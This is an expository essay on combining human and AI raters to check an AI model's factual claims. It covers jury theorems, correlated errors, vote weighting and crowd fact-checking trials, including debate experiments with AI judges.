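$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five raters are each independently right 70% of the time, there is a 30.9% chance that exactly three are right, a 36.0% chance that exactly four are, and a 16.8% chance that all five are, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and the developer would do better with one rater than with five. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each rater's accuracy is above one half and zero if it is below.

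Under these assumptions, a small group of mediocre raters can match an expert. A majority vote of nine raters who are each right 70% of the time is as accurate as one expert who is right 90% of the time. If each rater is right 65% of the time, matching the expert takes 17 raters.

### Raters who see the same misleading evidence

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming votes are independent just because the voters don't influence each other. Two raters who have never met can still make the same mistake because they read the same evidence, learned the same methods, or worked in the same noisy room. Raters who paste the same claim into a search engine will probably read the same pages, and a developer who shows them all the same AI critique adds another shared influence.

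Suppose that on five claims in six, the evidence is helpful and each rater has an 80% chance of being right. On the sixth, the pages that are easiest to find are misleading, and each rater has only a 20% chance. A single rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote now helps much less:

| Number of raters | Each right 70% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 70% of the time, but 20% on misleading claims |
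| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 83% |

The last column never rises above 83%, the share of claims with helpful evidence, so no number of these raters would match the expert who is right 90% of the time. Pooling makes accuracy worse on the misleading claims, where one rater has a 20% chance of being right and a majority of nine has a 2% chance.

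Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. It assumes that helpful evidence is at least as common as equally misleading evidence. That may be true across all the claims a model makes, but it could easily be false if a developer sends raters only the claims that an AI found difficult.

### How many independent raters is a group worth?

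Correlation gives a rough measure of how much raters' mistakes overlap. It is zero if one rater's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and 1 if two raters are always wrong on the same claims. If the average correlation between pairs of raters is $r$, then $n$ raters carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.2$, 100 raters count as 100 / 20.8, or about five. Hiring more hardly helps, because the formula can never give more than $1/r$, which is also five.

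The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one rater's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A correlation of $r$ between raters multiplies this by $1+(n-1)r$, so the average is as noisy as one from a smaller independent group. This helps in judging how far to trust a test score based on many votes. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten AI judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Their preference was statistically significant when all 1,000 votes counted as independent ($z = 2.03$), but not when each pair counted as one observation ($z = 1.52$).

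People often misread the formula as giving the accuracy of a majority vote. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, but they warn that this doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

Two groups of raters can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation, but majorities that differ greatly in accuracy. In the example with misleading claims, $r$ is 0.24. The raters in a second group might all get the easiest 36% of claims right and each be right 53% of the time on the rest, with independent mistakes. They too would be right about 70% of the time on average, with an $r$ of 0.24. But a majority of 1,001 such raters would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 83% in the misleading case. Individually weak raters can still be useful in large numbers if the evidence makes them slightly more likely to be right than wrong on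 every claim, but the majority will keep getting wrong any claims on which the evidence misleads most of them.

### Page's identity

Some factual questions have numerical answers, such as the population of a city, and a developer can average the raters' guesses. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that describes how well this works. If the true value is $t$, the guesses are $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and their average is $\bar g$, then

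$$(\bar g - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2$$

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three raters guess 90, 105 and 120. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The average guess is 105, so the variance of the guesses is (225 + 0 + 225) / 3 = 150. Subtracting 150 from 175 gives 25, which is the squared error of the average guess, since 105 is off by 5.

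The identity holds for any set of guesses, including correlated ones, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But the crowd doesn't always beat its best member. In this example, the rater who guessed 105 had the same error as the crowd. The identity also applies to true-or-false claims if raters give probabilities and true counts as 1 and false as 0.

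Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that groups whose members have varied tools can outperform groups of high-ability people at prediction as well as problem solving. The minus sign in the identity seems to support hiring for variety. But a new rater changes both terms on the right, as two possible additions to the group show:

| Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
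| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90, 105, 120 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 90, 105, 120 and 85 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 0 |
| 90, 105, 120 and 145 | 637.5 | 412.5 | 225 |

Both newcomers are less accurate than the average of the original three, and both increase the variance. The guess of 85 makes the crowd exactly right, because the other three were too high on average. The guess of 145 increases the variance far more, but it increases the average error by even more, so the crowd ends up 15 from the truth instead of five.

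Romaniega (2023) argues in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in this identity. For example, if every rater is exactly right, the crowd must be too, but no amount of variance ensures an accurate average. Varied raters help when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, but a developer can't tell from the spread of the guesses alone whether they do.

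### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver was a program with three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). It moved clockwise whenever one of its steps led to a higher number, and stopped when none did. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, until no solver could improve on the result.

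Over 50 trials, Hong and Page found that groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summarized the result as "diversity trumps ability" and added a theorem to explain it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the "diversity trumps ability" theorem was false as stated, because it needed to require that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the theorem is trivial with that condition added.

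She illustrated this with six kinds of solver, one of them the best, and unlimited copies of each. A group of 50 solvers picked at random will almost certainly contain all six kinds. But the best 50 from a random 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes gets stuck, that its copies get stuck in the same places, and that someone in the full set can always make progress, so the mixed group has to win. The result doesn't apply to an employer choosing among applicants, because there aren't thousands of identical copies of each applicant.

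Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation but thought it showed the benefits of randomness. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by their own measure, the groups did worse than the median random group.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) note that Page had shown the missing condition to be easy to add, and that Kuehn had argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points did little to undermine how political theorists use the result. They also tested Thompson's explanation. Hong and Page's measure compares step sizes position by position, so it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though the steps are the same. When Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible, those groups did beat random ones, which supports the original explanation that variety helps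 a group avoid getting stuck.

However, the same team found that the result depends heavily on the problem. When the numbers are completely random, the best solver on one circle has no advantage on the next, so "best" mostly means lucky. Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values more alike so that skill carried over between problems, as real expertise does. Groups of the best solvers then did slightly better than random groups, but the random groups moved ahead again when solvers had a wider range of step sizes to draw on.

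A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

Thompson seems right about the theorem, but the simulation shows a real effect under narrow conditions. The main problem with applying the model to rating factual claims is that it assumes every solver can tell which of two solutions is better, and raters who know less than the AI often can't. The model applies better to searching for evidence than to voting on it. Ten raters who search in different ways may find a page that ten similar experts would miss, but they benefit only if they recognise that it settles the question.

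### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority counts an expert and a novice equally, so adding weaker raters can make a group less accurate. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time works with two raters who are each right 65% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a simple majority of the three is right only 83% of the time.

The solution is to weight the votes. If mistakes are independent and equally common on true and false claims, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $p$ is

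$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so the weights add. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. If three such raters disagree with the expert, their combined weight is 1.86, so the expert's rating should stand. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the expert has a 58% chance of being right. If a fourth rater also disagrees, their combined weight rises to 2.48 and the expert's chance falls to 43%.

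This arithmetic can make a crowd look more useful than it is. The four raters outvote the expert only when they all agree, which is rare when each is right 65% of the time. Adding their votes to the expert's, with the best possible weights, raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.4%. And if all four got their answer from the same website, they should count as one rater, and the expert should easily outweigh them.

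The weights should also account for how often the model is right. If 90% of its claims are true, that counts as a vote for "true" with a weight of 2.20, the same as the expert's. A rater who is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10. If one such rater rejects a claim, the verdict should still be "true". Two rejections would produce a tie, and three would change the verdict to "false".

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

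A developer often has no answer key and so can't measure each rater's accuracy directly. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating it from the pattern of agreement among raters. The computer starts with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote, and works out how often each rater matches them. It then gives more weight to the raters who match most often, revises the answers, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each type of answer.

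With three raters and independent mistakes that are equally common on true and false claims, one can do a simpler version by hand. If raters $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of claims, then

$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of claims, Ana and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For Ana, this gives

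$$(2p_{\text{Ana}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.48\times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

so Ana is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla, without anyone checking a single claim. There is a second solution in which they are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, because agreement looks the same if everyone's answers are reversed. The developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance.

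The method fails when raters share a misconception. Suppose Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Carla are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer, because they rely on the same faulty reference book. Each of them agrees with Ana on 66% of claims. The calculation then gives Ben and Carla an accuracy of 100% and Ana only 66%. It treats the agreement caused by their shared book as evidence of accuracy, so the method would ignore the best rater whenever she disagreed with them.

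Real raters rarely overlap this completely, but partial overlap can remove the benefit of pooling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared ways of combining nine AI judges' verdicts on whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, the Dawid–Skene method 70.7%, and weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers only 72.2%. Knowing which judges are more accurate doesn't help much when they tend to be wrong together.

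Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure raters' accuracy and find shared mistakes. On a test of 100 claims with known answers, Ana would probably get about 90 right, while Ben and Carla would each get about 70 right and miss the same claims.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Weights can also let a well-informed minority outvote the majority, but only if the developer knows who is well informed. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that doesn't need this information and works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

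One example is the false claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people surveyed said yes, probably because they knew that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected most people to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predicted many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes was lower than the average prediction, so "no" was surprisingly popular, and it was correct.

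Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would vote yes if it weren't. People know these two figures but not which world they live in. If they initially consider both worlds equally likely, those who vote yes will predict 78% yes votes and those who vote no will predict 66%. The average prediction is about 73%. The actual figure is 60%, lower than predicted, which suggests that Philadelphia is not the capital.

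Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve this problem. On the Philadelphia question, people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

On 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on the general knowledge questions, which Mechanical Turk workers answered. Most of the predictions on those questions were close to an even split, so they gave the rule little information.

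The rule picks the answer that best fits what the group knows, which Prelec and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. It also depends on raters predicting accurately how others will answer. If 15% of raters believe a conspiracy theory and people predict that only 8% will, the theory is surprisingly popular, and the rule would choose it over the correct majority answer. Real raters might make this prediction error, although ideal reasoners wouldn't.

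In the hearsay example, suppose 80 of 100 raters find the exception for excited statements and say the court should admit the victim's words. The other 20 are lawyers who know about the right of confrontation. If the 80 predict that 90% of raters will say "admit" and the lawyers predict 85%, the average prediction is 89%. Only 80% say it, so the lawyers' answer wins. Without any lawyers, all 100 raters might say "admit". No prediction can be higher than 100%, so the rule would confirm the wrong answer.

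## What have trials of larger and more varied groups of raters found?

Much of the evidence on pooling factual ratings comes from news, because social media companies see far more stories than professional fact-checkers can check. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups of ordinary people could do some of this work. Facebook gave them articles that its systems had picked out for reasons such as being likely to be misleading or having spread widely. The researchers removed dead links and stories with no factual claim near the top, then drew 207 articles at random.

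The crowd raters were 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each rated 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. They saw only the headline and opening lines, except that half also saw which website had published the story. Three experienced freelance fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online.

The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. Asked to call each article true, misleading or false, or to say that they couldn't tell, all three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.38). They also scored each article's accuracy on a finer scale, where the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62. Allen and colleagues discussed a trial batch with them and found that the disagreements were reasoned rather than careless.

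The researchers then averaged the scores of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Among people who saw the source, the average score of a group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which is not significantly below 0.62. With a group of 22, the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly above 0.62.

This doesn't mean that 22 crowd raters beat a fact-checker. The crowd's figure is a correlation with the average of three professionals, while the 0.62 is a correlation between two individuals. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other, their correlation with the average would be about

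$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1 + 2\times 0.62)/3}} = 0.72$$

By that standard, the group of 22 came fairly close to matching one more professional, which is still a good result for people who read only a headline and a few lines. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article at the rates Allen and colleagues paid.

When a true article was paired at random with one that wasn't true, groups of 26 raters who saw the source gave the true one a higher score 86% of the time. Sorting articles into "true" and "not true" by the crowd's average score was 83% accurate when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74% accurate when they hadn't. Individual members often misjudged headlines even when their group did well.

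### A less favourable trial

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, concluded that ordinary users can't identify false and misleading news effectively in real time. For 39 days, they took the most popular recent article from each of three groups of low-quality websites (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither). They sent each article to about 90 American adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers, who all had to answer within 72 hours of publication. They used the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the reference label.

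A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. With simple rules such as taking the most common answer, crowds stayed below 63%, whether the researchers chose members at random or balanced them politically. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. One used 25 ordinary people and the other used ten with high political knowledge. Most of the other methods didn't improve on the simple rules, so part of the success of these two may be luck.

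Two members of the team, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, compared the designs and suggested three reasons for the different results:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Mainstream and low-quality sites | Low-quality sites only |
| Age of the articles | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What the crowd read | Headline and opening lines | Whole article |

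The first two probably matter most. A story from a site known for false news gives readers fewer reliable clues, and there may be no correction in its first three days. In the terms of the jury theorem, misleading claims, which most raters get wrong, were probably more common in the second trial. The benchmarks also differed. Godel and colleagues compared one fact-checker with the combined verdict of the others, the stricter comparison that the 0.72 above approximates.

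Allen and colleagues suggest that letting the crowd do research might help, but it might not close the gap. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) reviewed crowd-checking across the major platforms in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* and concluded that it is valuable but can't replace professionals.

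Neither trial provides much evidence about claims that need specialist knowledge. More than half of the 207 articles were political, and most adults know enough about politics, crime and celebrities to have some sense of whether a headline is plausible. When raters have no idea how two drugs interact, they have no such sense to pool.

### Unfamiliar scientific claims

Carro and colleagues tested groups on less familiar material and gave them a debate to read first. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image biological molecules and exascale computers. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true statement and one false but plausible statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had set a record by producing 59 megajoules of sustained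 fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a reaction.

The 507 participants, recruited online, could not consult outside sources. They first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion, and the researchers balanced the sample so that about half had answered correctly. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers wanted topics on which people hold weaker opinions than on COVID-19, the subject Rahman and colleagues had used.

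| What people did | Who | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questioned one AI adviser (consultancy) | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered about a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

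The gains from debate on the same claim were statistically significant for individuals and for both kinds of vote, but the gain on related claims was not.

People who changed their minds after reading a debate mostly switched to the true statement. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched, compared with only four of the 38 who started out right. In consultancies, people abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate, a little over 40%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than after debates.

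A judge who is right 57.6% of the time still provides a weak training signal, with a $J$ of about 0.15. The final scores for debate and consultancy are nine points apart, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The change within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the groups.

### How much did voting add?

The figures of 45.8% and 65.3% are both for groups of three, before and after the debate, so most of the rise comes from the debate, not from asking three people instead of one. Individuals who had read a debate were right about 59–61% of the time, depending on which experiments we include. Compared with them, a majority vote added a few points at most, and weighting by confidence added another three, or two more correct groups out of 72.

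That is about what the jury theorem predicts. If three independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate but had never met, so nobody could have swayed anyone else's vote.

The members' initial beliefs affected a group's accuracy much more than how the researchers counted their votes. After the debate, a group's majority vote was right 83% of the time if most members had started with the correct general belief, but only 42% of the time if most had started with the false one. Debate helped both kinds of group, but the typical member of the second kind was still more likely to be wrong than right, which voting can't correct.

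After a debate, people's confidence was somewhat informative about whether they were right. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments in the same data. By contrast, people on both sides of the question about Philadelphia were equally sure, and in the consultancies confidence rose but accuracy didn't. Weighting judgments by confidence may be useful only when people have heard the case against their answer.

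### Discussion after the debate

Some participants then discussed the claim in a chat room before giving a final answer. In one experiment, 127 people talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who made sure everyone took part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another experiment, 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change. Average confidence rose by about five points in both experiments.

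So discussion made people surer without making them more accurate. They had just read the best arguments two strong AI models could produce, and other non-experts probably had little to add. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work by Navajas and colleagues in which a minute of small-group discussion did improve collective answers. But people in that study hadn't read a debate first, so they would have had more to tell each other.

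The researchers ran similar tests with panels of AI judges. The models could already identify most of the true statements, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 85% of the time before any debate and without further instructions. To create disagreement, the researchers told some judges in each panel to hold the correct general belief and others to hold the false one. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the varied panels drew on five models from three companies. Each judge in the varied panels also got a persona with a particular religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status.

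| Method | Three judges, final accuracy | Seven judges, final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion, copies of one model | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, varied panel | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Majority vote, copies of one model | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, copies of one model | 55.3% | 62.1% |

None of the differences between panels of three and seven judges is statistically significant, but this is a weak test of whether panel size matters. The false belief had a majority of one (two to one or four to three) in half the panels, and the correct belief had a majority of one in the rest. When every judge is a copy of the same model and mostly follows its instructions, such panels will be right about half the time, whatever their size. We can therefore infer little about how seven independent raters would do on a real task.

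During discussion, the accuracy of varied panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of panels of seven copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The copies tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answers in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the instructions required a consensus, 54% of the outnumbered judges changed their answers, and the panel's accuracy fell significantly.

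When the judges were copies of one another, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% against 18% in panels of three). But in varied panels of seven, 28% of outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, and only 11% of those who were right gave it up.

Carro and colleagues call their results for groups preliminary, and they didn't test voting in varied panels. The varied panels differed from the others in both model and persona, so we can't tell which difference helped. The judges were told to argue sincerely from an assigned belief but also to revise it for good reasons, and doing both may be hard for a model. The judges in varied panels also followed their false beliefs less closely to begin with, so discussion may just have given them more chances to fall back on their own knowledge. No specialist checked the statements,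 and a specialist might well dispute the general statement, counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs.

Debate alone had mixed effects on AI judges without assigned beliefs. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why people gained more than most of the models.

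### AI raters that make the same mistakes

Using different models seems an obvious way to make a panel of AI raters more independent. How well it works depends on how often the models are wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this. It has the same form as kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the models' accuracy. For true-or-false questions, two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and independent mistakes would agree on a share

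$$c = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would therefore agree on 82%. Suppose they actually agree on 94%. The measure is then (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67, and of every ten mistakes the first model makes, the second makes seven as well. With independent errors it would share only one. On questions with more than two options, the full measure also checks whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how much probability they gave it.

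Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong and found the same trend. It also found more of these shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A developer who replaces three weak AI raters with three strong ones will probably get better individual verdicts but less benefit from combining them.

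Shared mistakes also distort the ratings that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will accept the wrong answer that results, so stopping models from judging their own answers isn't enough to remove the bias.

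Those models date from 2024, but newer models still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the overlap remained when the researchers used each vendor's more advanced version. Shared training may be the cause, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that all the AI judges missed. The paper's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

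### Mixing people and AIs

People are usually less accurate than current AI raters but more varied, which is the argument for combining the two. Abels and Lenaerts tested mixed crowds in *Wisdom from diversity* (2025). According to Carro and colleagues, mixed crowds outperformed both people alone and AIs alone in groups of two to 16.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and three people who are each right 75% of the time check the same claims independently. A developer keeps the AI's verdict unless all three disagree with it. On 100 claims, this corrects about 4.2 of the AI's ten mistakes and overturns about 1.4 of its correct verdicts, raising accuracy to 92.8%.

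But people tend to struggle with the same claims as the AI. If each person is right only half the time on the claims the AI gets wrong, and is still right 75% of the time overall, the corrections fall to 1.25 per hundred claims. The three people also overturn almost one correct verdict per hundred claims, so accuracy rises only to 90.3%. As with routing, the gain depends on how well people do on the claims the AI gets wrong.

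### Raters who secretly ask a chatbot

Some of the ratings from a seemingly human crowd may already come from AI. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media on contractors who help improve ChatGPT, some by rating and criticising its responses. Their instructions forbid them to use AI. Anonymous sources told Cox that companies had dismissed a number of them for doing so. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it catches.

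We don't know how common this is, partly because it is hard to detect. According to an internal document, the people who review contractors' work were not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, but to look for patterns such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. These signs may reveal a copied paragraph, but a rater who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true and then ticks a box leaves much less evidence.

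Copying can make individual raters more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose nine independent raters are each right 70% of the time, which makes their majority right 90% of the time. If five of them start copying a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, those five become more accurate, but they always vote together and outvote the other four, so the majority's accuracy falls to 85%.

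Weighting raters by how often they agree would make this worse, because it would favour the five copiers just as it favoured Ben and Carla, who shared a reference book. If the chatbot is the model that wrote the answers, or a similar one, it will also tend to approve that model's mistakes. The developer would believe that people had checked the answers when the chatbot had done most of the checking.

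Careless raters do less damage of this kind. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst. If one rater in ten answers at random and the others have a $J$ of 0.5, the group's average $J$ falls to 0.45. If that rater instead always gives the opposite of their honest verdict, the average falls to 0.40. Both kinds of rater slow training, but a modest number of them won't teach the model a particular false belief, as a shared chatbot could.

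### Which kinds of variety make a crowd more accurate?

People who recommend "diverse" raters may mean raters who know different things, hold different political beliefs, or come from different demographic groups. The trials provide quite different amounts of evidence about each kind of diversity.

Knowledge is the best-supported criterion for selecting raters. In the trial by Allen and colleagues, people with above-median political knowledge agreed with the fact-checkers more than the others did, and so did people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Selecting either kind of person made no significant difference in groups of 26, because the weaker raters' errors largely cancelled out, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers. Godel and colleagues also got slightly better results from knowledgeable crowds.

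These findings concern how much raters know, not how varied their knowledge is. The case for variety rests more on the reasoning about shared mistakes. A lawyer and a pharmacologist will tend to miss different things, so together they can cover claims that two lawyers can't. The news trials didn't test this. Allen and colleagues did test whether mixing intuitive and reflective thinkers helps, as an earlier study had reported, and found that mixed groups were no better than groups of reflective thinkers and perhaps slightly worse.

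Political balance protects the ratings against the charge that one side produced them, and it reduced accuracy little. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced one. Balance could improve accuracy where partisans lean in opposite directions by similar amounts, and Allen and colleagues cite other experiments in which balanced groups outperformed one-sided ones. They also note that the United States is a favourable case because its two parties are roughly equal in size. In a country where one group greatly outnumbers another, a representative crowd could vote to confirm a falsehood about the minority.

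None of these trials shows that varying raters' age, race or gender makes factual ratings more accurate. The closest evidence comes from the varied AI panels of Carro and colleagues, but giving a model a persona is a poor substitute for recruiting a person. Demographic variety may still help when it brings relevant knowledge. For example, someone who grew up in a village is more likely to know which language people speak there. But a developer who wants that knowledge can ask for it directly, and even a crowd that varies in every demographic respect may share a misconception about drug interactions.

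### When disagreement is part of the answer

Majority voting treats disagreement as error, which makes sense when a claim has one correct answer. If 80 of 100 raters say that Everest's summit is the point farthest from the Earth's centre and 20 say Chimborazo's is, the 80 are wrong, and the split is useful only for helping to find out who is right.

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a joke about a religion is offensive, and 80 say no. If the other 20 are the only members of that religion in the group, a verdict of "not offensive" hides the most important finding from the developer, which is that every member of the religion in the group judged the joke offensive. Neither side has to be mistaken, and a larger group would give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides without bringing the two sides closer to a correct answer.

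Carro and colleagues left questions about political values out of their experiment because those questions have no correct answer. A debate might change people's minds about a political value, but the change wouldn't show that their judgment had improved. To include such questions, the researchers would have needed other measures, such as fairness.

The fact-checkers in the trial by Allen and colleagues disagreed for good reasons about whether some articles were misleading, since that depends partly on what a reader would take from them. A three-way split among careful raters may describe such an article better than any single label.

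Questions of value can also contain factual ones. There may be no single answer to whether a joke is offensive, but the share of Catholics who find it offensive is a fact. A developer needs to ask a representative sample of Catholics to measure that share, so the accuracy of the answer depends directly on the raters' demographic make-up.
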